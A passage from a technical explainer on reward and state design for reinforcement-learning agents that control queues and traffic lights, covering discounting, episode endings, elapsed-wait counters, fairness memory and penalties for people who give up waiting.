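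In the original side-road example, maximising the average would not help, because serving the driver raises the cost of every later step. Georgiev and colleagues describe the same problem for a robot that returns to the start whenever it reaches its goal. An endless loop elsewhere can have a lower average cost than repeated trips to the goal, unless the designer adds a large enough bonus for arriving. A convex penalty for waiting solves the problem at the junction, because the average cost of an endless wait then grows without limit.

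Theory for average-reward learning is less complete than for discounted learning. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) explains that discounting guarantees that each round of exact updates brings the estimated values closer to the correct ones, a guarantee that average-reward learning lacks. Murthy and colleagues prove that their method works even when queues can grow to any length, but they assume that no policy the agent might try lets the queues grow for ever. A policy that never serves a road with regular traffic breaks this assumption, so the designer would have to rule out such policies beforehand.

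### Training runs that end

Most designers train agents in runs of limited length, and waiting after a run ends adds no penalty. Without discounting, a driver who arrives with r steps left can add at most r to the total penalty, so the agent serves the driver only if r is greater than C. With C = 120, it never serves a lone driver in a run of 100 steps. In a run of 1,000 steps, it serves only those who arrive in the first 880.

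The best policy in such a run depends on how much time is left. Dewanto and Gallagher compare this to basketball, where a shot from beyond half court makes sense only in the final seconds. An agent that can tell how much time is left will learn to stop serving people who take a long time to serve near the end, as Decima did with its large jobs. If it can't, it has to learn one response for the whole run, which may suit neither the beginning nor the end.

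Ending each run at a random time removes the predictable finish, but it again limits the total penalty for waiting. A 1% chance of ending at every step has the same effect as γ = 0.99, so an endless wait again gets a total penalty of 100. To raise that limit to 1,000, the designer needs runs that last 1,000 steps on average.

Experiments by Wan and colleagues show that an agent's behaviour can depend greatly on whether it counts reward after a failure. In one task, a humanoid robot earned reward for moving forward and returned to its starting position whenever it was about to fall. One agent learned to maximise reward only up to that point. Another also counted later reward, minus a penalty of 10 for each restart. With one of the algorithms, the first agent restarted about once in 10,000 steps and earned 6.2 per step, while the second restarted 164 times in 10,000 steps and earned 8.0 per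 step. The first agent avoided falls because a fall ended its reward, but the second accepted them because it could keep earning reward after restarting.

At the junction, ending a run removes everyone still waiting, so the agent isn't penalized for leaving them unserved. A final penalty of at least C for each of those people corrects this. With a penalty of exactly C and no discounting, leaving the driver until the end gives a total penalty of r + C, compared with C for serving the driver now. With discounting, the same penalty is enough as long as C is below 1/(1 − γ).

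Removing the restarts altogether could make training much harder. In Wan and colleagues' tasks without restarts, agents often got stuck in poor positions or wandered through situations where they learned little. Adding occasional random restarts generally led to much better policies. A traffic agent could have similar trouble if an early mistake fills a road and the agent never learns to clear it.

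### Setting the values

A designer can estimate C by running two simulations from the same moment of heavy traffic, one that serves a lone person and one that leaves them waiting. C is the difference in everyone else's total wait. If the largest value of C is 500 person-steps, a flat charge requires γ above 0.998, and fixed-length runs should last several thousand steps so that only a small share of people arrive too late to be worth serving.

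If the agent can't learn well with such a high discount factor, the designer can lower it and use a waiting penalty that grows with the length of the wait. If a lone driver's penalty is the square of the wait w, one more step of waiting adds 2w + 1. The designer can solve 2w + 1 = (1 − γ)C for w, with C in the same units as the penalty, to check how long the driver would wait. If that is too long, the designer can increase the penalty for long waits before training begins.

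## Check whether the agent can tell how long someone has waited

A squared penalty makes it worthwhile to serve the side-road driver after 34 steps, but the agent can act on this only if its observation changes while the driver waits. The designer can check this before training by looking for two histories that end in the same observation but have different waiting times. If the best action differs between them, the agent needs more information.

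At the junction, the agent observes 10 drivers on the main road, 1 on the side road and a green light for the main road. This observation is the same whether the side-road driver has waited 2 steps or 200. Under the squared penalty, the agent should keep the main road moving after 2 steps but change the lights after 200, so the observation fails the check. Under the flat charge, the observation passes because the best action is the same in both cases.

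At a real junction the counts fluctuate, so the observation would not stay the same for 200 steps. The driver might get through when the main road is quiet. But that depends on the traffic, not on how long the driver has waited, and at rush hour a quiet moment may not come for a long time.

### What an agent without memory can do

A deterministic policy always takes the same action for the same observation. If it has no memory and defers the side-road driver once, the next observation is identical, so it keeps deferring forever. Its only alternative is to serve every driver immediately.

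An agent that acts at random has more options. For example, it could change the lights with probability 1/34 at each step while a driver is on the side road. The average wait would then be 34 steps, which matches the best plan under the squared penalty. But about 5% of drivers, or (33/34)¹⁰⁰, would wait more than 100 steps, and about a quarter would get through within 10 steps, sooner than the penalty justifies. The average squared wait would be 2,278, about twice the 1,156 it would be if every driver waited exactly 34 steps.

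The table compares the expected total penalty over 100 steps, with the same squared penalty and changeover as before. The last two columns describe the waits if the run continued.

| Policy | Needs the elapsed wait | Expected penalty | Average wait | Share waiting over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never serve | No | 20,000 | No end | All |
| Serve at once | No | 16,828 | 1 step | None |
| Switch with chance 1/34 | No | 16,488 | 34 steps | 5% |
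| Switch with chance 1/19 | No | 16,274 | 19 steps | 0.4% |
| Serve after 34 steps | Yes | 15,706 | 34 steps | None |

The best random policy here serves with a probability of about 1/19 and closes roughly half of the gap between serving at once and serving after 34 steps.

In other problems, the loss from a missing piece of information can be arbitrarily large, as Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan show in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. In their example, an agent faces two situations that look the same. Action A earns a reward in the first and an equal penalty in the second, and action B does the opposite. The agent moves to the other situation after a correct choice and stays where it is after a wrong one.

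With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that can tell the situations apart earns a return of 10. The best deterministic policy without memory earns 1 once and then loses 1 at every step, for a return of −8. Choosing at random gives 0. Alternating between A and B gives at least 8, even though the agent never learns which situation it is in. But Singh and colleagues point out that alternating takes "memory of time elapsed".

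Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, note that when the agent can't observe the full state, the best policies without memory are generally random, and prove that a limited amount of randomness is always enough. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes randomization as a way to simulate memory "to a certain extent", though finding the best randomized policy without memory is computationally hard.

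*Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) questions whether random policies are better in general, and favors deterministic ones where predictability and safety matter. For example, at a traffic light with a switching chance of 1/34, one of two drivers who arrive in identical traffic could wait 1 step and the other 150. Randomness prevents endless deferral at this junction, but it is a poor substitute for telling the agent how long drivers have waited.

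### When the reward depends on a wait the agent can't observe

Under the squared penalty, the driver's next step of waiting adds a penalty of 2w + 1, where w is the number of steps already waited. That is 1 for a new arrival and 401 after 200 steps. If the observation leaves out w, the reward isn't Markov with respect to what the agent observes.

*About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) studies rewards of this kind. In one example, a taxi has to pick up its passenger by a deadline. The paper attaches clocks to the rules that set the reward and, when time moves in whole steps, includes the clock values in the agent's state.

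If the agent can't observe how long someone has waited, the value it learns for each observation is an average over the hidden situations behind that observation, weighted by how often each one occurs in training. Singh and colleagues prove this for TD(0) and Q-learning, two standard algorithms that update each estimate using the next reward and the estimate for the next observation.

Suppose the agent switches with probability 1/34 at each step. Across all the steps at which it observes a driver on the side road, the driver has waited 33 steps on average, so the next charge averages 2 × 33 + 1 = 67. The agent learns to expect 67 both for a new arrival, whose true charge is 1, and for the driver who has waited 200 steps. If the agent defers more often, long waits become more common and the charge it expects rises for every driver, including new arrivals.

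The average also hides that the charges keep growing. Without discounting, TD(0) estimates the driver's total remaining charge as if each further step added 67. With 34 more steps expected, the estimate is 67 × 34 = 2,278. A *Monte Carlo* estimate adds up the charges that actually followed each observation and averages the totals. It gives 4,522, almost twice as much, because it includes the growth in charges.

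This difference can serve as a test for the Markov property. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) compares value estimates from two settings of the same learning algorithm, such as TD(0) and Monte Carlo. It proves that the estimates agree if the observation has the Markov property, and almost always differ in a broad class of problems where it doesn't. With the flat charge, both methods estimate the driver's remaining charge at 34, so the difference is zero. With the squared penalty, the difference is 2,244.

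The test covers only situations that occur while the agent is running. If the agent serves every driver at once, the elapsed wait never grows and the two estimates agree, so the designer should run the test with a policy that leaves some drivers waiting. If the estimates differ, the missing information could be the elapsed wait, the time left in the run or cars beyond the sensors. To check whether it is the elapsed wait, the designer can add that to the input and see whether the difference shrinks.

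### The last packet problem

Wireless networks can strand data in the same way. Nearby links interfere with each other, so a scheduler must choose which ones transmit at each moment. A well-known rule gives priority to links with long queues and can handle any load the network can carry, but it can fail when a flow of data ends.

*Delay-Based Back-Pressure Scheduling in Multihop Wireless Networks* (Ji, Joo and Shroff, 2010) calls this the *last packet problem*. No more packets arrive behind the last packet of a flow, so its queue stays very short. Other queues keep refilling, so the scheduler keeps choosing them. The last packet is like the side-road driver, because the number the scheduler uses doesn't change however long the packet waits.

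A small simulated network had two continuous flows and one short flow of 10 packets, all present at the start. The continuous flows each brought in 3 packets per time slot on average, well below the network's limit of 4.44. Even with this spare capacity, the delay of the short flow's oldest waiting packet grew linearly over a million slots, as it would for a packet that never moves.

The remedy was to replace queue length with the delay of the oldest packet in each queue. This delay rises at every slot until the scheduler serves the packet, so even a queue of one eventually gets priority. When packets cross several links, the rule compares delays at successive links. In the same simulation, the short flow's delay stayed close to zero. Ji and colleagues prove that the new rule can handle the same loads as the old one.

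They also tested both rules on a larger network with nine flows, one of which sent data in occasional bursts. Average queue lengths were similar under the two rules, and by Little's law so were average delays. But the queue-length rule produced a much longer tail of extreme delays for the bursty flow, which carried too little data for its delays to show up in the average.

A growing queue can also cause starvation. Steiger and Li (2026), in *On the Robustness of Age for Learning-Based Wireless Scheduling in Unknown Environments*, consider a scheduler that must deliver a minimum amount of data from each sensor. If bad weather blocks one link, its backlog of unmet delivery requests keeps growing, so a scheduler based on queue length keeps choosing that link and starves the others. Their learning scheduler instead uses the age of the oldest request, which rises by only 1 per slot and can fall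 by much more than 1 after a single delivery. This gives the other links a better chance of being chosen. In their experiments, the scheduler stayed stable through such disruptions and recovered quickly.

Traffic engineers have adapted the queue-length rule as *max-pressure control*, which gives the green light to the movements with the highest "pressure", usually based on how much longer the queue is before the junction than after it. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calls the vehicle count a "snapshot" that doesn't reflect the delay drivers have experienced. It describes a 2018 controller by Wu and colleagues that instead uses the time since the first vehicle in each queue entered the network.

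At the example junction, with equal weights for both roads, such a controller would serve the side-road driver after about 10 steps, once that driver had waited longer than the driver at the front of the main road. This is much sooner than the 34 steps under the squared penalty, because the rule does not account for how many people the switch delays. Wu and colleagues also proposed a version that combines the first vehicle's time with the queue length.

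### What junction agents observe

Many learning agents for traffic lights receive counts but no waiting times. SUMO-RL's *Traffic Signal* page lists the toolkit's default observation:

- the current green phase
- whether that phase has lasted for its minimum time
- the density of each incoming lane, meaning the number of vehicles divided by the number that would fit
- the queue in each incoming lane, meaning the number of vehicles moving slower than 0.1 m/s, again divided by the number that would fit

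If the side-road lane has room for 20 cars, one stopped car gives a density and queue of 0.05 each, whether it has been there for 2 seconds or 200. The minimum-time entry changes only once during a green phase, so the agent can't use it to measure a long wait.

But the default reward is the difference reward, which adds back a driver's whole wait when the driver leaves. The agent can't predict whether that will be 2 seconds or 200, so the toolkit's defaults fail the check. Designers can easily add the missing information, because SUMO-RL lets them write their own observation and already has a function that returns the accumulated waiting time in each lane.

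Recent research systems differ in what their agents observe. The agents in *HALight* (2026) observe the number of waiting vehicles, the number of vehicles in the incoming lanes and the signal phase. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) adds the accumulated delay of the first vehicle in each lane, which is enough to distinguish a new arrival from the driver who has waited 200 steps. But it drops that delay for a simulated network based on Monaco, to reduce noise and make learning more stable, so the agents there can no longer read a long wait directly from their input.

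*Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a reward based on queue lengths and the longest current waits of vehicles and pedestrians. It describes the observation as occupancy data from the area around each signal, with vehicles detected within 10 to 15 metres and pedestrians within 5 to 10. Occupancy alone doesn't show how long anyone has waited, so a designer who copies this reward should also give the agent the waiting times.

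### Whether a recurrent network can count for itself

A designer might deliberately leave out elapsed waiting times and use a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. Such a network could detect when the side-road count changes from 0 to 1 and count the steps from there.

Recurrent networks can learn to track elapsed time. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained agents to find and pick up a red ball in a small grid world. Each attempt lasted at most 32 steps, and the reward for success shrank with time. An agent with an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, succeeded in 95.0% of attempts on new maps, compared with 61.9% for a small network without memory. A linear model could predict the current step fairly accurately from the LSTM's internal state (R² = 0.84, where 1 is perfect).

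But when Reveron-Fonseca gave the small network the step number as an extra input, its success rate rose to 90.7%. Most of the LSTM's advantage had come from knowing the time. Knowing the time probably helps because of the averaging described above. An agent that can't tell the time has to assign one value to an observation that is worth more early in the attempt than late. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends giving agents the remaining time for the same reason.

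This evidence comes from one simple task with small networks and short runs. The LSTM also needed only one clock, which started with the attempt. At a junction, the agent needs at least one clock for each road, and each clock has to start when a driver arrives.

Long waits are harder to learn. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) tests whether agents can remember a signal from the first step until the end of a run. Agents whose training passed corrections back through only one step struggled even with moderately long runs. Other training methods reach further back. A five-minute wait with a decision every five seconds lasts 60 steps, so the designer should check that the method can reach back that far.

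A network with memory can also learn to track elapsed time when it should track progress on the task. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, tested a robot controller that had to move a cube a set number of times and then press a button. Its memory held 32 images, sampled evenly over the attempt and labelled with the time. When they made the robot pause twice for five seconds, it succeeded in 16 of 50 attempts instead of 47, and in nearly all the failures it pressed the button too early. When they kept the pauses out of its memory, its success rate recovered.

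The robot had learned from steadily paced demonstrations, in which elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed moves in 89% of cases, so it relied on time instead of counting the moves. Adding pauses to the training data did not solve the problem.

This controller stored images and learned by imitation, so the result doesn't apply directly to a recurrent traffic agent. But a traffic agent could learn a similar shortcut. If simulated drivers usually reach the side road soon after its light turns red, the time since its last green light is a good estimate of how long they have waited. An agent that learns to rely on this estimate could stop traffic on a busy main road for someone who has just arrived.

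Even an agent that remembers every observation can't always work out how long someone has waited. Suppose a pedestrian gives up and walks away in the same step that another arrives. The count stays at 1 and the lights don't change, so the observation history is the same as if the first pedestrian had stayed. Any network would need a better sensor to distinguish the two cases.

If the system already records arrival times, giving the agent the elapsed wait is safer than relying on it to learn to track the wait itself. Otherwise, the designer can test a recurrent agent by varying when the side-road driver arrives while keeping the rest of the traffic the same. If the agent is tracking that driver's wait, it should change the lights later when the driver arrives later. If it changes them at the same time in every run, it is probably timing the change from something other than the driver's arrival.

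## Add elapsed waits to the state at a manageable size

If the system records when each person arrived, the designer can give the agent everyone's elapsed wait. The simplest record has one counter per person. The program that runs the queue starts the counter at 0 when the person arrives, adds 1 at every step, and deletes it when they leave. Before each decision, the agent receives the counters along with its usual inputs, such as the position of the lights.

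### Why the counters are enough

Under the squared penalty, when someone who has waited w steps waits one more, their penalty grows by 2w + 1 and their counter increases to w + 1. Both numbers can be computed from w alone, so the agent doesn't need the rest of the history. The same is true of any penalty that depends only on w.

The Markov property also requires the state to determine the probability that each car or job leaves next. At a junction, the state must include the current setting of the lights and the order of the cars. On a computing cluster, it must include the remaining running time of each job. If traffic varies over the day, the state also needs the time, and if cars arrive in groups from another junction, it needs the setting of the lights there. The counters already cover behaviour that depends on the wait itself, such as a driver running a red light after 60 steps.

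Ji and colleagues base their proofs about wireless networks on a state that lists how long every packet in every queue has been in the network.

*A Reinforcement Learning Environment For Job-Shop Scheduling* (2021) gives the agent seven numbers for each job in a factory. Two of them are waits: the idle time since the job's last operation and its total idle time so far. If jobs or patients pass through several stages and the penalty depends on their total wait, a counter that restarts at each stage isn't enough. The paper argues that its seven numbers are enough to reconstruct the current schedule, and it leaves out other numbers because they would slow down the simulation and the neural network.

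### How large the record becomes

An agent that stores what it learns in a table needs a separate entry for every combination of waits. With waits of up to 100 steps, one counter for each of two queues gives about 10,000 combinations, and one for each of five queues gives 10 billion. A neural network needs only one more input per counter, but its number of inputs is usually fixed, while the number of people waiting keeps changing.

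Many designers therefore show the agent a fixed number of those waiting. *Deep Back-Filling* describes each visible job by its elapsed wait, its requested running time and the number of processor cores it needs. Earlier schedulers showed the agent only the jobs at the front of the queue. If none of those fit on the free cores, the agent had to wait, even when a job further back would have fit. *Deep Back-Filling* splits the view between the front and the back of the queue, so the agent sees every job at least once, when it arrives. With 20 visible jobs, this cut the average wait by 49%.

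Showing the agent only the newest jobs is dangerous. Among the versions with ten visible jobs, the one that showed only the back of the queue had the lowest average wait. But it also ran fewer of the jobs that needed more than half the cluster, because the agent could no longer see them, and so couldn't choose them, once newer jobs had arrived. This happened even though the reward included the total waiting time of every job in the queue. The paper advises against using this version in a real system.

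### Shorter records

If people in a queue leave in order of arrival, adding the wait of the person at the front to the state may be enough. Koole, Nielsen and Nielsen (2012), in *First in Line Waiting Times as a Tool for Analysing Queueing Systems*, use this wait as the main variable in place of the queue length. Nielsen (2010), in *Call Center Capacity Planning*, explains that it rises with the clock until an agent answers the first caller, then drops by the time between that caller's arrival and the next one's. For example, if the first caller has waited 30 steps and the second arrived 12 steps after the first, the wait drops to 18. When callers arrive at random at a constant rate, the odds of each drop don't depend on anything earlier, so this wait has the Markov property.

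It also gives the expected charge. Suppose at most one person arrives per step, with probability p, and the person at the front has waited h steps. Under the squared penalty, the expected charge for the next step, if nobody leaves, is

2h + 1 + ph².

The first part, 2h + 1, is for the person at the front, and ph² is for everyone behind. With h = 30 and p = 0.1, they are 61 and 90. This record is less reliable when people arrive in bursts, leave from the middle of the queue or don't go in order of arrival.

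Nielsen also explains why queue length is a poor substitute for waiting time. Some call centres let a second group of staff take calls once a queue passes a limit. A limit of 20 callers might mean a short wait when 100 people are answering phones, but a very long one at night when only a few are.

In one of Nielsen's examples, a method used the oldest waits in its state to find the best policy for such a call centre. That policy answered more callers within their target time than a fixed rule did, but calls of one type that missed the target tended to wait longer than under the fixed rule. The objective counted only the share of calls answered on time, so it gave no credit for using the recorded wait of a caller who was already late.

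A designer can instead count people by *age band*, such as waits of 0–9 steps, 10–29, 30–59, and 60 or more. This takes four inputs per queue, however many people are waiting. The agent can't distinguish waits within a band, even though the next charge for one person in the 30–59 band can range from 61 to 119. It also can't tell when someone is about to move to the next band. A band should therefore start at the wait where the best action changes, such as 34 steps at the example junction. That point changes with the traffic, so a busy junction needs several narrow bands.

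A third option is to give the agent the number of people present, N, and the sum of their waits. If nobody leaves, the next charge under the squared penalty is exactly

Σ(2w + 1) = 2Σw + N.

But these two numbers don't determine the charge that remains after someone leaves. Suppose two people have each waited 50 steps in one queue, while in another queue one person has waited 100 steps and the other has just arrived. Both queues have N = 2 and Σw = 100, so the next charge is 202 in both. If the longest-waiting person now leaves, the charge for the remaining person is 101 in the first queue and 1 in the second. Serving the longest-waiting person therefore lowers the charge by about twice as much in the second queue, but an agent that observes only N and Σw can't tell the two queues apart.

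Adding the oldest wait to this record would account for the first departure but not the second. For a side road with one driver, the count and sum are enough, because the sum is that driver's wait. The designer should keep separate totals for each road, since a single total for the junction would mix the lone driver's wait with everyone else's.

### Counters that stop at a limit

*Real-time Dispatching and Relocation of Emergency Service Engineers* (2019) tracks each broken machine's waiting time with a counter that stops at a fixed limit and stays there until repair starts. This keeps the number of states finite, but the agent can't distinguish between waits longer than the limit.

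Suppose the counters at the junction stop at 60. This does no harm with 10 drivers on the main road, because the agent should serve the side-road driver after 34 steps. With 30, it should wait 94 steps, but the observation stops changing at step 60, so an agent without memory or randomness must either serve the driver too early or never serve them. If one driver has waited 61 steps and another 5,000, both counters read 60, although the next charges are 123 and 10,001.

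Capping the penalty at 60 steps as well would restore the Markov property, because all waits past the cap would incur the same penalty. But, as with the capped charge described earlier, the agent might never serve the driver, because the penalty would level off at 121 per step, below the 189 that serving the driver adds when the main road has 30 drivers. A cap is safe only if it is well above the longest wait at which the agent still has to make a decision.

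Leaving the counter uncapped causes a different problem for neural networks, which often give poor estimates for inputs far outside their training range. In *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces*, Pavse, Zurek and colleagues (2023) studied this problem by training agents to choose which queue to serve when queues could grow without limit. Agents trained in the usual way let the queues keep growing in every test. In one test with two queues, about 40% of such an agent's actions served an empty queue.

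To fix this, Pavse and colleagues compressed the inputs with a square root, a logarithm or a *sigmoid*, a curve that levels off at 1. They also penalized increases in a power of the queue lengths, such as the sum of their cubes. Together, these changes kept the queues under control except under very heavy loads. In a difficult test with two queues, compression alone did not stop them from growing, but leaving compression out made the results much worse.

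Elapsed waits can also grow without limit, so compressing them should help. A logarithm is probably the safest choice because it still separates very long waits. Pavse and colleagues warn that a sigmoid can make large values nearly identical. They compress only the network's inputs and calculate the cost from the original values. Using the original values matters here too, because compressing waits in the reward would weaken the penalty for long ones.

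### Fairness as a property of the history

Alamdari and colleagues describe in general terms what an agent has to remember. Their running example is a shop that hands out doughnuts. A *status function* turns the history into one number per person, such as how many doughnuts each has received, and a second function combines these numbers into a fairness score.

The designer also chooses when to compute the fairness score. *Long-term* fairness is scored only at the end of the run, *periodic* fairness at regular intervals, and *anytime* fairness at every step. *Bounded* fairness is scored at moments that meet some condition, such as each time the shop has given away another dozen doughnuts.

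For a queue of N people, the state can include each person's elapsed wait w, and the score at each step can be −(2Σw + N). These scores add up to the squared running charge. Scoring only at the end would miss a driver who waited 99 steps and got through just before the run stopped. If scores are periodic, the state must also include the time since the last assessment. An agent facing the monthly fine on English hospitals, for example, would need to know the date.

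Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough to make the status depend only on the present state if and only if two conditions hold. The status must have finitely many possible values, and a machine with finitely many internal states must be able to compute it from the history. When both hold, they build such a machine for each possible value and use the machines' combined internal states as the memory. Conversely, they show that any finite memory that works is already a machine of this kind.

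An uncapped wait can grow without limit, so no finite memory can track it forever. But a run of 1,000 steps needs only about 1,000 values per counter, and Alamdari and colleagues make the same point about runs of limited length.

### Kinds of memory and the FairQCM algorithm

In the main experiment, the shop has five customers and bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps. Each customer is at the counter with probability 0.8. If the agent gives the doughnut to an absent customer, the doughnut is wasted and the reward is 0. Otherwise, the reward is the sum of ln(1 + doughnuts received) over all customers, which favours an even split.

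Alamdari and colleagues compared several kinds of memory:

- *Full* keeps every customer's total.
- *Min* subtracts the lowest total from all of them, so 7, 6, 6, 6 and 6 become 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0.
- *Reset* keeps the totals but returns them to 0 whenever they are all equal.
- *RNN* has no explicit record and relies on a recurrent network.

Subtracting the minimum would be risky for waiting times. Waits of 100 and 90 would become 10 and 0, the same as waits of 10 and 0. Under a squared penalty, we could still decide which of two people should go first, because the extra penalty for the wrong order depends only on the gap between their waits. But we would need their actual waits to decide whether to hold up the main road for either of them.

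Their algorithm, *FairQCM*, learns from invented experiences as well as real ones. Suppose the agent gives a customer a doughnut when the totals are 3, 3, 2, 3 and 3. Those totals don't affect who comes to the counter next, so the program can work out what the reward and the new totals would have been if the old ones had been 4, 5, 3, 4 and 5, and train on that experience too. In this experiment, it added as many as 32 invented experiences for each real one, with every customer's total one or two doughnuts higher.

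Alamdari and colleagues prove that the estimates in the table-based version converge to the correct values under the standard conditions for Q-learning. The program must choose the invented memories before it receives the action's outcome. If it invented experiences only after lucky outcomes, the agent would learn to expect such outcomes too often.

FairQCM achieved the highest fairness score over ten training runs of 1,000 episodes. The recurrent network did better than some of the explicit memories, and it learned sooner not to waste doughnuts. FairQCM also did best in a lending simulation with two groups of two applicants, where the agent had 40 steps to even out the number of loans to each group. All the methods reached the required 10% profit margin.

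In the doughnut experiment, FairQCM trained on batches of 2,048 experiences, while the agents with Full, Min and Reset memories used batches of 64. Some of FairQCM's advantage may therefore have come from the larger batches rather than the invented memories.

### A memory that fades

The totals in the doughnut shop only go up. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) proves that the memory needed to store them therefore grows with the length of the run. If steps are counted from 0 and a person can gain up to u at each one, their total after step t can be anything up to (t + 1)u. Recording it to within Δ takes at least (t + 1)u/Δ different values. For n people, the number of combinations is that figure to the nth power. With ten people, u = 1 and Δ = 1, there are about 10²⁰ combinations after 100 steps and 10⁴⁰ after 10,000.

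Storing averages instead of totals doesn't solve this, because updating an average requires the number of steps so far, which also keeps growing. Kumar and Yeoh's alternative is to let the past fade:

Z(t) = γₚ Z(t−1) + u(t).

Here Z is the memory for one person, u(t) is what that person gained at step t, and γₚ is a decay factor between 0 and 1. If u(t) is never more than u, Z can't exceed u/(1 − γₚ), however long the run lasts. With a decay factor of 0.99, an event loses half its weight after 69 steps, and the total weight equals that of 100 steps counted at full weight.

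In a test of the idea, ten people competed for two items at each step. An item was usually worth between 0 and 1 to the person who got it, but for two of the ten it was always worth at least 0.8. The reward weighted fairness at 0.9 and the total value handed out at 0.1. Each agent trained for a million steps, in episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps.

An agent without memory kept choosing the two advantaged people. Agents with full memory did well in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps they were no fairer than the agent without memory. Agents with fading memory learned fair policies at every episode length. A decay of 0.9 was enough when the reward responded to everyone's total, while 0.99 worked better when the reward depended only on the worst-off person.

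These results don't isolate the effect of the state. Kumar and Yeoh used each type of memory both in the agent's input and to calculate the fairness reward, so the agents had different objectives. They also note that some of the weaker agents were still improving when training stopped, and that full memory might succeed with much more training.

The program deletes a person's elapsed-wait counter when they leave. Unlike running totals, these counters therefore stay small in a queue that serves everyone reasonably soon, however long the system runs. They grow without limit only if the agent keeps passing someone over, which is when they are most useful to the agent.

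A fading memory is a poor replacement for such a counter. If the memory adds 1 for each step someone waits, its value after w steps is (1 − γₚʷ)/(1 − γₚ), the same formula as the discounted running charge. The table compares a fading memory with other ways to record a wait.

| Steps waited | Counter capped at 60 | Logarithm, ln(w + 1) | Sigmoid | Fading memory, decay 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.10 | 0.88 | 2.0 |
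| 34 | 34 | 3.56 | 1.00 | 28.9 |
| 100 | 60 | 4.62 | 1.00 | 63.4 |
| 300 | 60 | 5.71 | 1.00 | 95.1 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 100.0 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 8.52 | 1.00 | 100.0 |

The fading memory reaches 95 after 300 steps and never passes 100. In principle, one could recover the exact wait from enough decimal places, but a network is unlikely to learn to distinguish 99.996 from 100. A decay of 0.999 would separate these waits better, giving 259 after 300 steps and 993 after 5,000, but longer waits would still be hard to tell apart.

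If the memory tracks a road instead of a person, it can also mislead the agent after someone leaves. When a driver leaves after waiting 60 steps, the memory still reads 45, so the next driver to arrive seems to have been waiting for a while. A fading memory makes more sense when the designer wants to make up for the earlier waits of people who return often, such as researchers who submit jobs to a cluster every day.

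### Long waits are rare in training

Even with exact counters, the agent may not learn what to do about a very long wait, because it seldom encounters one. Suppose that during training it serves the side-road driver with probability 1/19 at each step. Only about one driver in 50,000 then waits more than 200 steps. As the agent improves, such waits become even rarer. If a fault or a sudden surge in traffic later leaves someone waiting 500 steps, the agent will have had hardly any training on how to respond.

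*Position* (2024), a paper about how researchers evaluate reinforcement learning, describes the same difficulty in general terms: agents get few chances to improve in situations they rarely visit. In its experiments, starting runs from a wide range of situations improved the policy across the whole environment, including in situations the agent would seldom have reached by itself.

At the junction, the designer can start some training runs with a driver who has already waited 100, 500 or 2,000 steps. The rest of the starting state has to fit that wait. For example, a driver can't have waited 500 steps at a light that turned red 20 steps ago. Most runs should still start normally, so the agent gets enough practice with everyday traffic.

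The source of the starting states matters too. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) also finds that rare but important situations can slow learning, and it takes its extra starting states from expert demonstrations. Such demonstrations would probably help little with long waits, because an expert controller seldom leaves anyone waiting that long. The designer would have to set the waits directly or take them from records of faults and overloads.

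FairQCM offers another way to supply the missing experience. If a driver who has waited 5 steps stays at the red light for one more, the program can add copies of that step in which the driver had already waited 50, 500 or 5,000, each with the correct charge. This takes much less computation than simulating the waits, but it works only with algorithms such as Q-learning that can learn from experience their current policy didn't produce. It also assumes that the length of the driver's wait doesn't affect how the traffic behaves. If drivers start to run the red light or turn around after 60 steps, the copies with longer waits will be wrong unless the program also simulates that behaviour.

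## Charge for people who give up waiting

When someone gives up and leaves, the program deletes their counter and the waiting charge stops. The agent saves as much as if it had served them, without holding anyone else up. A waiting charge alone therefore gives the agent a reason to let people leave. The designer can correct this with a separate charge for each departure, but has to choose its size and decide whether it is the same for everyone. (People whom a simulator or sensor drops while they are still waiting need a different remedy.)

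### The least patient are the cheapest to neglect

Suppose a waiting person gives up with chance θ at each step, and each step of waiting costs 1. If the agent never serves that person, the expected cost is

1 + (1 − θ) + (1 − θ)² + … = 1/θ.

If a waiting person adds a penalty of 1 per step and leaves with probability θ after each step, the expected total penalty for never serving them is 1/θ. This is 100 for someone with a 1% chance of leaving per step and only 10 for someone with a 10% chance. The total is the same as for an endless wait with a discount factor of 1 − θ, so abandonment caps the penalty even without discounting. With a discount factor γ as well, the cap is 1/(1 − γ(1 − θ)), or about 50 at γ = 0.99 and θ = 0.01.

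In the side-road example with spare capacity, serving the driver imposes a one-time cost of C = 120 on the others. Without discounting, the agent serves a driver who would wait forever. But if the driver has a 1% chance per step of turning round and leaving, the expected cost of not serving them is only 100, so the agent does best by never changing the lights.

A squared penalty gives less protection than before. The earlier discounting calculation still applies, with θ in place of 1 − γ. At θ = 0.01 the agent again serves the driver after 14 steps. At θ = 0.1 it waits 138 steps, and by then fewer than one driver in a million would still be waiting.

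Now add a charge p for each departure. Under the flat waiting charge, deferring the driver for one step and then serving them if they are still there costs 1 + θp + (1 − θ)C. Serving now is cheaper when

1/θ + p > C.

With C = 120, the driver with a 1% chance of leaving needs p above 20, and the driver with a 10% chance needs p above 110. Setting p equal to C is enough for both.

### A priority index

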